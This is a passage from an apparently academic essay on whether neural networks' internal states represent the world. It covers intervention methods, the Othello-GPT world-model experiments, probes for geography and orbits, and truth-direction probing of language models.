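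This gives the state content that could be true or false. If both faces are smiling but a researcher sets Q to "no match", Q is wrong, and the final answer will be wrong too as long as P is right.

Changing activations may also help with Cummins's point that maps and activation spaces have no boundary between fitting and not fitting. Suppose the network stores Q as a coordinate that can take any value between −1 and 1. A researcher could raise it gradually and find that the answer flips at 0.2. The network's own behaviour would then set the boundary, rather than an engineer's choice of tolerance. The boundary might move depending on the network's other activations, and many states have no such boundary. For example, the robot just drives a little further as its hidden value rises.

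Errors that the network makes by itself are harder to explain. Suppose it treats a smile and a grin as a match and gives a wrong answer. We could say that it follows the simple algorithm and has misrepresented the two faces. But we could also write a longer algorithm that checks for matches and counts a smile and a grin as a match. This algorithm describes the network perfectly, and under this description Q isn't wrong.

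Geiger and colleagues recognise that misrepresentation seems to depend on preferring a less accurate description over a more accurate one. They suggest doing so because simpler algorithms may generally be more useful for prediction, and because the wider system may treat the wrong answer as an error and tend to correct it. The same problem arises with the robot. "Drive to the chosen door's position" describes three of its four trips to within 0.15 metres, while "drive 0, 1.1, 1.9 or 3.2 metres" describes all four exactly. The 3.2 is an error only under the first, less accurate description.

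### When any network matches any algorithm

There is a further problem with getting content from causal roles, because a flexible enough translation can find almost any role in almost any network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this under five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are
- every layer gives different inputs different activation vectors
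- in every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output
- the network is large enough, and suitably arranged, for the algorithm's steps to fit into its layers
- the network gives the right answers on the task.

The proof allows any reversible translation between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, however complicated. Roughly, since each input has its own vector, the translation can compute from a vector which pictures went in and whether the second pair matches. After a swap, it can produce a vector that leads to the algorithm's answer, since at least one exists. The translation could therefore be doing the computation that the researchers credit to the network. Sutter and colleagues say their proof relies on a form of extreme overfitting.

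The second and third assumptions don't always hold exactly, though Sutter and colleagues argue that they are close to true in practice. The proof also doesn't guarantee that anyone could find the translation from a limited number of examples, so the researchers tried to learn some translations.

The experiments used small language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, and sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, which recorded whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a flexible non-linear translation, even models with random weights matched the algorithm on 100% of swaps. Those models couldn't do the task at all, so this result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the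 task only after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible translation worked almost perfectly from the start of training.

A linear translation fitted the algorithm well only once the model was fully trained, and its success roughly followed the model's progress. That makes linear translations look more trustworthy. But Sutter and colleagues say they can't formally justify this intuition, and their linear translations were sometimes more accurate than the model itself, so the translations may have learned part of the task too. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear translations will miss information that small networks sometimes store non-linearly, while those who allow any translation will find whatever algorithm they look for.

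In 2024 Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned of a related way for interventions to mislead, an "interpretability illusion" that can arise when researchers change only a subspace of the activations. Others disputed their argument. An invented robot shows how this could happen. Besides the value it normally steers by, it has a number u that records the door's position but has no effect on the motor, and a number v that is always 0 in normal use but would otherwise add to the distance driven. Suppose an engineer swaps values along the direction that mixes u and v equally. The difference in u from B to C is 0.8, so the swap adds 0.4 to both numbers, and the robot drives 0.4 metres further. In normal use neither number affects where the robot goes, so the result wrongly suggests that it steers by this direction.

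### Predicting what happens with new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept Sutter and colleagues' theorem and compare it with older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle. Putnam and Searle claimed that if "running a program" is defined loosely enough, physical systems trivially run all sorts of programs. The usual reply was that a system runs a program only if its parts affect each other as the program's parts do. The theorem is stronger than the older arguments because it holds even with a requirement of this kind.

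They accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm that some translation, however complicated, matches to it, because researchers can use the match to control the network. But most of these matches are poor explanations. A good explanation should also let researchers predict what a network will do with inputs that nobody has tried yet.

Suppose a child succeeds with faces and shapes, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child really works out P and Q, the same method should work for pairs of arrows. The equivalent test for a network is whether a translation fitted to some inputs still works for others. Sutter and colleagues trained a translation on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with different names. Geiger and colleagues cite a study by Huang and others in which variables found with linear translations helped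 predict whether models would succeed on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira.

They add that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the translations the theorem guarantees, but this was true of only some of the algorithms. On the same task, the flexible translations worked almost perfectly for two algorithms but stayed at about 50% accuracy for one that copied the first picture.

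Testing on new inputs rules out many proposed causal roles, roughly as requiring exploitation rules out many structural correspondences. Many algorithms match a network under some translation, but few of those matches will hold for inputs that weren't used to fit them. Geiger and colleagues say that claims about representation depend heavily on what researchers want to explain. The reply is still more than a matter of taste, because researchers can't choose the results of these tests, even though they choose the inputs.

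Changing activations doesn't explain misrepresentation, however. The simple algorithm for matching pairs and the longer one with an exception for grins make the same predictions about arrows. They differ only about a smile and a grin, where the longer one correctly predicts what the network will do. Calling the network's state false therefore requires another reason to prefer the simple algorithm, such as the task the network was trained to do.

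Williams and colleagues raise a different doubt, about whether there is a single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating one level as the real one, and Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers should likewise judge a division by how well it helps them understand, predict and control a network. If two divisions do this equally well, the same error might be a misrepresentation under one division and a later step's misuse of a representation under the other.

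### Moving the door instead

A successful intervention is good evidence that a network uses a state, but it doesn't show whether the state describes something, gives an instruction or has no content. On all three views, replacing 1.1 with 1.9 should send the robot to C. The same goes for the vector that Merullo and colleagues used to turn countries into capitals.

Experiments that swap activations change the network but leave the world as it is. Suppose a robot is given the letter D, its network produces a hidden value of 3.2, and it drives 3.2 metres, but door D is 3 metres away. If the builders then move the door to 3.2 metres, the letter, the hidden value and the distance driven stay the same, but the robot now reaches the door. If the hidden value represents the door's position, it has gone from false to true. If it is an instruction to drive 3.2 metres, the robot carried it out both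 times. Swapping activations could not reveal this difference, because it depends on how the state relates to something outside the network.

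## Whether learned world models are about the world

*World models* are internal structures that mirror a domain and help a network handle tasks in it. For most of the networks that researchers credit with world models, they can't change the domain itself. These networks learned from records of a domain, such as lists of moves in a game, place names in text, or the coordinates of planets. The records share some of the domain's structure, so what a network has learned could match either the records or the domain. On the exploitation view, the content of what it has learned depends on which match explains the network's success.

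### Learning Othello from lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. For example, if a row has an empty square, then two of the opponent's discs, then one of the player's own, the player can move in the empty square. If the last disc were also the opponent's, that row wouldn't allow the move.

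Goldstein and Levinstein's main example, Othello-GPT, is a small language model that Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained to continue lists of moves in the game Othello (*Emergent World Representations*, 2022). Its vocabulary had 60 symbols, one for each square that players can move to (the four central squares start full). The researchers gave it no description of the board and didn't specify that, for example, C4 is next to B4. They trained one version on human championship games and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. The championship version predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time and the random-game version 0.01%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

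A network could do this by memorising games. To test for that, Li and colleagues trained another version on 20 million games, none of which began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. Its error rate on the ordinary test games was still only 0.02%.

In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman uses this result to argue against the idea that language models are look-up tables, which store each input with the right output. A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 doesn't include 13 × 12, and a table of games that never begin with C5 has no entry for a game that does. A defender of the look-up view could propose a looser table that groups similar inputs. A translation program using such a table might translate "kitty" as the French word for "kitten" because the two words share pairs of letters. Yetman replies that these groups would be representations of features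 of the input. He accepts that models sometimes rely on look-up, and claims only that representations drive some of their behaviour.

This is a good argument against the idea that the network relies on a table of whole games. But small patterns of discs that occur after C5 also occur in other games, so a network with many rules about small patterns would pass the test too. Yetman warns that behaviour can't show how a system succeeds. For example, a driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have a map, or may have tried every street. He uses probes and interventions as evidence about what Othello-GPT does, and takes no position on whether such representations are about text or the world.

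### Discs that are "mine" or "yours"

Li and colleagues first trained linear probes to decode whether each square was black, white or empty. These probes misclassified at least 20.4% of squares at every layer, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. The 1.7% error rate that Goldstein and Levinstein cite came from small non-linear probes at the best layer, compared with 25.4% for the untrained network.

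*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) introduced the linear probes that could tell "mine" from "yours". A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent. On the same network, these probes were 99.6% accurate at the best layer, compared with 75% for probes that classified discs as black or white.

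Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is "mine" when

m = c × t

is 1. To get the colour back, a probe has to compute c = m × t. No weighted sum of m and t has the right sign in all four cases, so a network that stores them along separate directions hides the colour from a linear probe. A non-linear probe can compute the product.

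The result also helps to settle what the codes are about. If every disc changed colour and the turn passed to the other player, the legal moves would stay the same, so legality depends on m rather than on c. The network therefore succeeds because its codes match whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. A disc that stays black throughout the game alternates between "mine" and "yours". Nanda and colleagues take this as a warning against projecting human preconceptions onto a network.

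Some of a probe's accuracy might still come from the list of moves rather than from anything the network computed. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Garg (2026) tested how well the board can be predicted from who placed each disc, ignoring later changes of colour. This baseline got 80% of squares right when they were labelled black, white or empty, so the linear probe's 74% in Garg's comparison is no evidence that the network computed anything more. With the labels mine, yours and empty, the baseline got 81% and the linear probe got 99%, which Garg puts at 92% of the possible improvement. So the network had computed which discs had been flipped.

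### Editing the board inside the network

To find out whether the network uses this information, Li and colleagues adjusted its activations until the non-linear probe reported a board with one disc changed. They then compared the network's top N choices with the N legal moves on the new board, and counted both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. Nanda and colleagues ran a simpler version that added a vector to the activations:

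x′ = x + αd,

where d is the direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on one square and α sets the strength. The numbers below are errors per case, not percentages.

| Change to the board | Errors without the edit | Errors with the edit |
|---|---|---|
| One disc, board reachable in legal play (Li) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| One disc, board unreachable in legal play (Li) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change of owner by adding a vector (Nanda) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
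| Disc erased by adding a vector (Nanda) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

The unreachable boards are the most informative. No sequence of legal moves leads to them, so the network can't have memorised what to play there, yet it produced moves that would be legal. Rules about small patterns could still explain this, because an unreachable board can consist of rows that occur in ordinary games.

In one case that Li and colleagues illustrate, the disc they changed went back to its original colour at the next layer, and the edit lasted only when they repeated it at later layers. The later layers may have recomputed the disc's colour from information that the edit hadn't touched. This explanation is simpler than saying that the network noticed a mistake and corrected it.

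### Many small rules

Some researchers think Othello-GPT has no coherent model of the board, only a "bag of heuristics" that each work in a limited range of situations. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis that reached this conclusion.

Nanda and colleagues also found evidence of shortcuts. From about the middle of the game, the network often computed the correct legal moves at least one layer before their probes could decode the whole board. This became more common towards the end, when most empty squares are legal moves and a simple rule might be enough. The pattern remained when the probes had to get only 90% of the squares right, or only the squares that made the moves legal. But editing the network's representation of the board still worked late in the game, reducing the errors from 1.99 to 0.11 per case, so the network seems to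 use both the board and shortcuts.

OthelloGPT could use small rules together with an internal representation of the board to predict legal moves. A rule such as "this square is legal if the next disc is yours and the one after it is mine" needs information about who owns those discs. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for individual units that follow rules, but it describes the network as updating a board and then using it to predict moves. Rules make the board representation unnecessary only where they go directly from past moves to legal ones. If such a rule explains the network's success late in the game, the content at that stage may concern only which squares are empty.

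The board code is also an odd sort of map. When Camp's mapmaker moves one marker, its distance from every other marker changes at once. Changing one disc in Othello-GPT's code doesn't have to change the other 63 squares, so the code resembles a list of short claims. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, which a separate probe for each square ignores. A network could combine them by using one vector sᵢ for each square and one vector lᵢ for the label on it:

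board = s₁ ⊗ l₁ + s₂ ⊗ l₂ + … + s₆₄ ⊗ l₆₄,

where ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. The vector for "mine" would then be the same on every square. If Othello-GPT works like this, it joins something like a subject (E6) to something like a predicate (mine), and the result could be true or false. This would give a small example of how a network combines contents into facts.

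### Which board the codes are about

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes Othello-GPT as having an internal model of an external state. It compares discovering this model to finding two kinds of seeds arranged in a grid that shows the exact position in a game still in progress. But a program generated the 20 million random games and nobody played them, so physical discs don't help explain why the network learned to predict them.

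Suppose two people play on a real board and type their moves into the network, and a sleeve turns over a disc unnoticed. The network's code for that disc no longer matches the disc on the table. On Shea's account this probably isn't an error, because the network's success is explained by the match between its code and the position that follows from the moves under the rules. If engineers then trained the network to play well on real boards using a camera, the same code could come to be about the physical discs.

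The rules and the moves completely determine the position in Othello, so the position can't change while the list of moves stays the same, whereas Poland could move its capital while people went on writing "Warsaw". The position is a fact about the list of moves, but it differs from other such facts, like which moves tend to occur together, because it explains which moves are legal next. It is reasonable to call the position part of "the world", but the Othello case doesn't show that a network trained on text can represent physical objects such as coconuts.

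*MetaOthello* (2026) comes closer to separating the position from the moves. Its networks learned from several variants of Othello, some with different rules, so the same list of moves can lead to different boards. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" still worked for each variant, though less well in networks trained on a mixture. If an opening is legal in two variants, such a network might encode the board for one while the players are using the rules of the other. The encoding would then be false about the actual game, even though the network had made no computational error.

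The basic finding holds across several kinds of network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' features to the board without supervision, and find that the models learned very similar features.

### Places and colours

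Places allow a better test of whether content is about the world, because a place and the way people write about it can come apart. In "Language Models Represent Space and Time" (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark reported that probes could decode the coordinates of named places from Llama-2's activations. But names also give away locations. Garg predicted the coordinates from strings of two to four letters in the names alone, and got an R² of 0.61 for places around the world and 0.46 for places in the United States. He then measured how much of the remaining variance the published probes explained:

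share recovered = (R² of probe − R² of letters) / (1 − R² of letters).

The probes recovered between 63% and 77% of the variance that the letters in the names left unexplained. For example, if the letters alone give an R² of 0.61, a probe that recovers 70% of the remainder has an R² of about 0.88. Spelling therefore can't account for the map of the world. It might account for the map of New York City, where the letters gave an R² of 0.33 and the published probes got 0.22 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 0.36 for the largest. Borough names and street numbers could explain most of this. The same caution applies to time, since a name such as "Windows 95" contains a date.

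Even if a network doesn't rely on the spelling of place names, it could put Lyon near Marseille by learning only which names occur together, because people often mention neighbouring towns together. Researchers could test for this by predicting coordinates from how often pairs of places occur together in the training text, and comparing these predictions with a probe's. Even if the probe did better, they would still need to show that geographical accuracy explains the model's success, as Williams proposed for capitals.

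Li and colleagues report that in 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found a geometric connection between activations in BERT, an early language model, and a standard three-dimensional space of colours. As with Williams's "navy" and "turquoise", the connection could come from how people use colour words.

Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick's work on colour, as Yetman describes it, tested a language model's behaviour. They gave the model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name codes from another part. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they paired codes and names at random. When they rotated the colour space, so that each code got a new name but the relations among the colours stayed the same, the model scored 36%.

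The rotated result supports the idea that the model uses relations among colours, because memorised pairs of codes and names can't explain it. It also illustrates Newman's objection to Russell. The same structure worked equally well when the code for one colour was paired with the name of another, so the examples in the prompt, rather than the structure alone, determined which code each name stood for.

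### Taxi routes and detours

A network can predict nearly every next step correctly without having a coherent map. Vafa and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), using networks trained on taxi routes. If two routes end at the same junction, a network with a coherent map should predict the same possible continuations for both. One network, trained on random walks through the streets, scored 100% when the test covered only the next turn, but 50% when it included the longer continuations needed to tell junctions apart. This network's match with the possible next turns explains much of its success, but the evidence that it matches the whole street plan is weaker.

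The researchers also tested the two versions of Othello-GPT and found that the one trained on random games had recovered the true structure of the game, but the championship version hadn't. When they replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones, the random-game version went on to complete almost perfect games, while the championship version failed immediately. Experts avoid many legal moves, so a network that imitates them can do well without learning what would follow from those moves.

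High probe accuracy can be weaker evidence of a world model than it seems. Li and colleagues' non-linear probes decoded 90.6% of squares correctly from the championship version at its best layer, but this success did not carry over to games that departed from familiar lines of play.

### Using the board for a new task

Vafa and colleagues later asked whether networks use their supposed world models when they learn something new. In their Othello test, they gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network briefly on a small sample of labelled games, and looked at its predictions for other games. They repeated this with many sets of labels. If the network learns in terms of boards, two lists of moves that lead to the same board should get the same prediction, while lists that lead to different boards should often get different ones. The two scores are based on

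respecting the board = P(same prediction | same board)
distinguishing boards = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards).

On the scale they report, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

| Network | Respecting the board | Distinguishing boards |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on Othello moves | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba, no earlier training | 0.30 | 0.93 |
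| Mamba, trained on Othello moves | 0.68 | 0.73 |

Transformers are the type of network used in Othello-GPT, and Mamba is a different type. Learning to predict moves did not make the transformer better at treating identical boards alike, and it made the transformer worse at distinguishing different boards.

The networks tended to group boards that had the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to output the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. So perhaps the content was only the set of legal moves, not the board.

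The exploitation view can explain this pattern. If the task sets the tolerances, errors about discs that don't affect which moves are legal fall within them. However, linear probes on Othello-GPT got nearly every square right, including squares that made no difference to the next move. A disc that doesn't matter now may matter later, and a transformer can use what it computed at earlier moves. The board therefore remains a better candidate for what Othello-GPT represents than the current legal moves alone.

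How a network learns a new task also doesn't settle what its states are about now. Suppose an engineer retrains the corridor robot's motor stage for a new task on only a few examples. The new stage might rely on the number that tracks the lights' brightness, because that number varies more than the door values. This would show that the robot doesn't readily use its door values for new purposes, but those values could still have been about doors.

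### Predicting orbits without forces

The best-known result in the 2025 paper concerns planets. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted planets' positions with an R² above 0.9999, even in systems it hadn't seen. They then trained it to predict the gravitational force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

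where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. For our own solar system they supplied 1% of the true forces as training data, and the network's other predictions were poor. Next, they trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. In five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force depend on cos(cos(2.19m₁)). A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities led to the correct law every time.

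Part of this test was harder than it looks because a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun. A network given only positions can hardly infer the mass or the size of the force, while the comparison model was given the mass. But this doesn't explain the network's poor predictions for our own solar system, where it had some true forces to learn from.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the way the data was encoded. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own symbol, so at the start of training the symbols for neighbouring positions were no more related than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues probed the trained network's vectors for these symbols and recovered each coordinate with an R² of only about 0.86. In the recovered coordinates, a circular orbit appeared as four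 fuzzy clouds. Without accurate distances, the network was unlikely to be able to compute a force that depends on them.

In smaller experiments with waves, they found that the error in this internal map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15,

where V is the number of bins and D the amount of training data. Doubling the number of bins makes the error about 2.5 times as large, and doubling the data makes it about 2.2 times smaller. They also trained networks on continuous coordinates, adding noise to the inputs so that small errors wouldn't build up. With a long history of positions to look at, these networks fitted an ellipse to the orbit and continued it, much as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, they developed internal representations of force.

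The short history makes this almost inevitable. Over a short interval Δt, the next position is roughly

r(next) ≈ 2r(now) − r(previous) + (Δt)² a,

where a is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass. A network that sees only two positions and predicts the third accurately has to compute something equivalent to a. The experiment refutes the idea that transformers can't represent forces, but it doesn't show that they would discover forces when an easier method is available.

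A network that fails to represent forces may still represent something about planets. Kepler's ellipses describe real orbits, even though he had no law of gravity. The original network succeeds because it matches the positions and shapes of orbits in the simulation. The results are evidence against its representing force, but not against its representing position.

### Results that would embarrass each position

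Othello is a difficult case for the view that activation spaces are accurate but never true. Each square is mine, yours or empty, with nothing in between, and the rules decide which differences matter. Cummins could reply that the activations vary continuously and that the probe rounds them off. That reply would be hard to defend if the network rounded them off too, so that its predicted moves switched abruptly, and at the same point in many different games, as researchers gradually changed a disc's code from "yours" to "mine". The blurred map of the solar system fits his view much better, because it is natural to call the map distorted but hard to say which part of it is false.

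The exploitation view predicts that editing the encoded board should change the network's moves accordingly, and it does. It would count against the view if researchers could scramble the codes for all the discs that don't affect the next move without harming any later prediction, because the match between those codes and the discs would then explain nothing. Defenders could reply that the codes represent something narrower, such as the legal moves, but if they can always find some match after seeing the results, the view predicts little.

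Sceptics about content can accept all the results of these experiments and say that Othello-GPT turns lists of moves into further moves using a structure that resembles a board. The variants in *MetaOthello* could pose the strongest challenge to this view. Suppose a network encodes a board under the wrong rules until a move reveals which variant the players are using, and then changes every affected square at once. The simplest explanation is that the network had been wrong about the game. A sceptic could still say that the structure had resembled one board and now resembles another, which suggests that no experiment of this kind would force sceptics to give up their view.

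The poor transfer to new tasks is the worrying result for defenders of belief-like states. The board codes do well on Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements of accuracy and use, but Othello-GPT uses them only to predict moves. Someone who believes that a disc on E6 is black can use that belief to choose a move, count the discs or say who is winning. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to judge which colour had more discs, and those that scored better on the board tests tended to learn this better. A more direct test would be to edit a general language model's code for one disc after it has read the record of a game, then ask it for a legal move and the number of black discs. If only the move changed, it would be hard to call the edited state a belief about the disc.

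## Whether truth directions are evidence of belief

Othello-GPT uses its board codes for only one game, whereas beliefs can be about anything. Language models seem to contain a more general structure, a *truth direction*, along which the activations for true sentences separate from those for false ones. If a model's activation for "Paris is in France" lies towards the true end, it is natural to say the model believes Paris is in France.

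### Marking a sentence as true

The inference from truth directions to belief combines two claims: that a feature marks whether the sentences a model reads are true or false, and that some state inside the model is itself true or false. The first could hold without the second, just as a machine can sort good coins from fakes into separate trays without either tray being a fake.

Suppose engineers fit the corridor robot with a green light and let people type in claims about the doors. The light comes on when the distance in the claim is within 0.15 metres of the stored value.

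| Typed claim | True to within 0.15 m? | Stored value | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Door B is at 1.0 m | yes | 1.1 | on |
| Door B is at 2.0 m | no | 1.1 | off |
| Door C is at 2.0 m | yes | 1.9 | on |
| Door C is at 1.0 m | no | 1.9 | off |
| Door D is at 3.0 m | yes | 3.2 | off |
| Door D is at 3.2 m | no | 3.2 | on |

A researcher who tried only doors B and C would conclude that the light marks true claims. The light's accuracy on those doors would be some evidence that the stored values roughly match the doors, since otherwise it would be accurate only by luck. But it wouldn't show that the stored values can be true or false. The light would behave the same way if the stored value 3.2 were an instruction to drive 3.2 metres, or if it had no content at all.

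The light's content is just as uncertain. It could mean *this claim is true*, in which case it is wrong about door D, or *this claim agrees with the stored value*, in which case it is never wrong. A list of the claims that turn the light on doesn't show which meaning is correct.

### A search for truth without labels

To train a probe on labelled sentences, people must already know whether each sentence is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to do without the labels. They worried that models trained to imitate people would repeat people's mistakes, and that models trained on ratings would learn to make mistakes the raters couldn't detect. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, looks for a direction in the model's activations that is logically consistent, for example in giving a statement and its negation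 opposite truth values.

The method turns each question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activation from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect the last word. It then fits a linear probe. If p(x⁺) is the probe's output for the "Yes" text and p(x⁻) its output for the "No" text, the penalty for each question is

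(p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻)))² + min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))².

The first term is zero when the two outputs add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe that always gave 0.5 would also make that term zero, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 have a total penalty of 0 + 0.01 = 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 have a total penalty of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested probes trained without labels on six models and ten sets of questions. Their averages exclude one model that had been trained on most of the questions. The probes were 71.2% accurate on average, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for probes trained with labels. They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. Most models weren't affected, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA,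 fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on UnifiedQA's activations rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, as if the model still encoded the right answers to questions it now got wrong.

The penalty can't be what picks out truth, though, because any feature that flips between "Yes" and "No" does equally well.

| What the probe tracks | Are cats mammals? (Yes, No) | Is Sydney the capital of Australia? (Yes, No) | Average penalty |
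|---|---|---|---|
| What is true | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.01 |
| What careless writers say | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |
| The opposite of the truth | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.01 |

As the last row shows, the method doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true". For their evaluations, Burns and colleagues chose whichever end gave the higher accuracy, which requires knowing some answers. They also describe a way to choose the end without labels.

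### Bananas, sheds and Alice

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can have zero penalty by tracking any feature h that assigns 1 or 0 to each question, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. Such a probe has p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The proof doesn't show that training will find these probes. What training finds depends on which features are prominent in the activations, and Farquhar and colleagues saw no reason to expect the most prominent one to be knowledge.

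They tested this on film reviews, with probes that differed only in their random starting values and were supposed to recover whether a review was positive. They added "Banana" to a random half of the texts and "Shed" to the rest. Accuracy at identifying positive reviews fell to chance, and many probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly.

In a more realistic version, the prompt described an expert called Alice and stated her opinion of each review. The probes recovered Alice's opinion rather than the tone of the review. The feature they found could be a representation of what Alice believes, but Farquhar and colleagues point out that it might only register whether the word for Alice's opinion matches the word at the end of the text.

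In a third experiment, the model had to work out Alice's opinion from examples. In these, she answered questions about the topics of texts correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. These probes still did well on other topics, so they hadn't simply failed. Two other unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answers.

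Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem. A model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing what various people, political groups and cultures believe. Each of these sets of beliefs is roughly consistent, so adding more consistency requirements won't separate the model's own beliefs from those it attributes to others. For much the same reason, Herrmann and Levinstein require more than coherence before they count a representation as a belief.

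### Sentences with "not" in them

Training a probe on sentences labelled true or false rules out some of the features it might track instead of truth, but not all of them. Herrmann and Levinstein tested the probes that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on sentences such as "Penguins can fly", and found that their accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the data included negated sentences. This happened even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences.

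A probe that detects whether a sentence pairs things that usually go together would fail in this way.

| Sentence | True? | City and country go together? |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes |
| Paris is in Germany | no | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes |
| Paris is not in Germany | yes | no |

Association and truth are indistinguishable on the first two sentences. If a probe that tracks association is right about 80% of ordinary sentences, it is right about only 20% of their negations, so its average accuracy is 50%. That fits the drop Herrmann and Levinstein found, although other explanations might too.

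Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tried to exclude explanations like this. They wrote sets of simple, uncontroversial sentences about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, together with negations and combinations using "and" and "or". When they plotted the activations of the LLaMA-2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters, the true and false sentences within each set formed separate groups.

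The directions often agreed from one set to another, but not always. The directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" sentences were opposite in the 13-billion-parameter model but the same in the 70-billion-parameter model. In the smaller model, the directions for sentences about cities and for their negations were opposite in early layers, then became perpendicular, and lined up in later layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models, and perhaps later layers, form more abstract features, with something like "close association" coming before something like truth.

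They also checked whether the direction might just mark probable text. This was a reasonable worry, because for sentences about cities, truth had a correlation of 0.85 with the probability the model gave the sentence. But the correlation was −0.63 for negated sentences about cities and −0.89 for negated sentences about Spanish words. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. A direction that marks true sentences in both the ordinary and the negated sets can't be marking probable text.

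To find where the model stores this information, the researchers gave it one sentence labelled "TRUE" and another labelled "FALSE", then asked it to label "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They replaced activations with ones from a run in which the city was Toronto, which made the claim true. Three groups of activations affected the label. One was over the city's name, another was just before the answer, and the third was over the end of the sentence and its full stop, where the model could have information about the whole claim. Changing activations along the directions the researchers had found also made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false.

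The directions that did this best were the simplest. Instead of fitting a boundary, Marks and Tegmark took the average activation for true sentences and subtracted the average for false ones,

θ = μ(true) − μ(false).

A fitted boundary may tilt to avoid interference from another feature, so it can classify sentences well without pointing along the direction the model uses.

This is good evidence that large models mark simple sentences as true or false and use the marks when asked for a label. It goes well beyond what Azaria and Mitchell had shown. But a model that labels a sentence "TRUE" has not yet used the claim for anything else, as it would if it recommended an umbrella in Herrmann and Levinstein's test. Similarly, if the robot's green light also controlled a printer that printed "TRUE", it would still be unclear whether the stored values were descriptions or instructions.

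### What a truth direction compares

The small model that Ravfogel and colleagues trained shows how a network can come to mark truth much as the green light does. Roughly, when the model reads a subject, it subtracts a vector for the subject and adds one for the attribute it has memorised. When it reads an attribute, it does the reverse, adding the vector for the subject that goes with that attribute and subtracting the one for the attribute itself. For "France" followed by "Paris", everything cancels:

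−France + Paris + France − Paris = 0.

For "France" followed by "Rome", nothing does:

−France + Paris + Italy − Rome.

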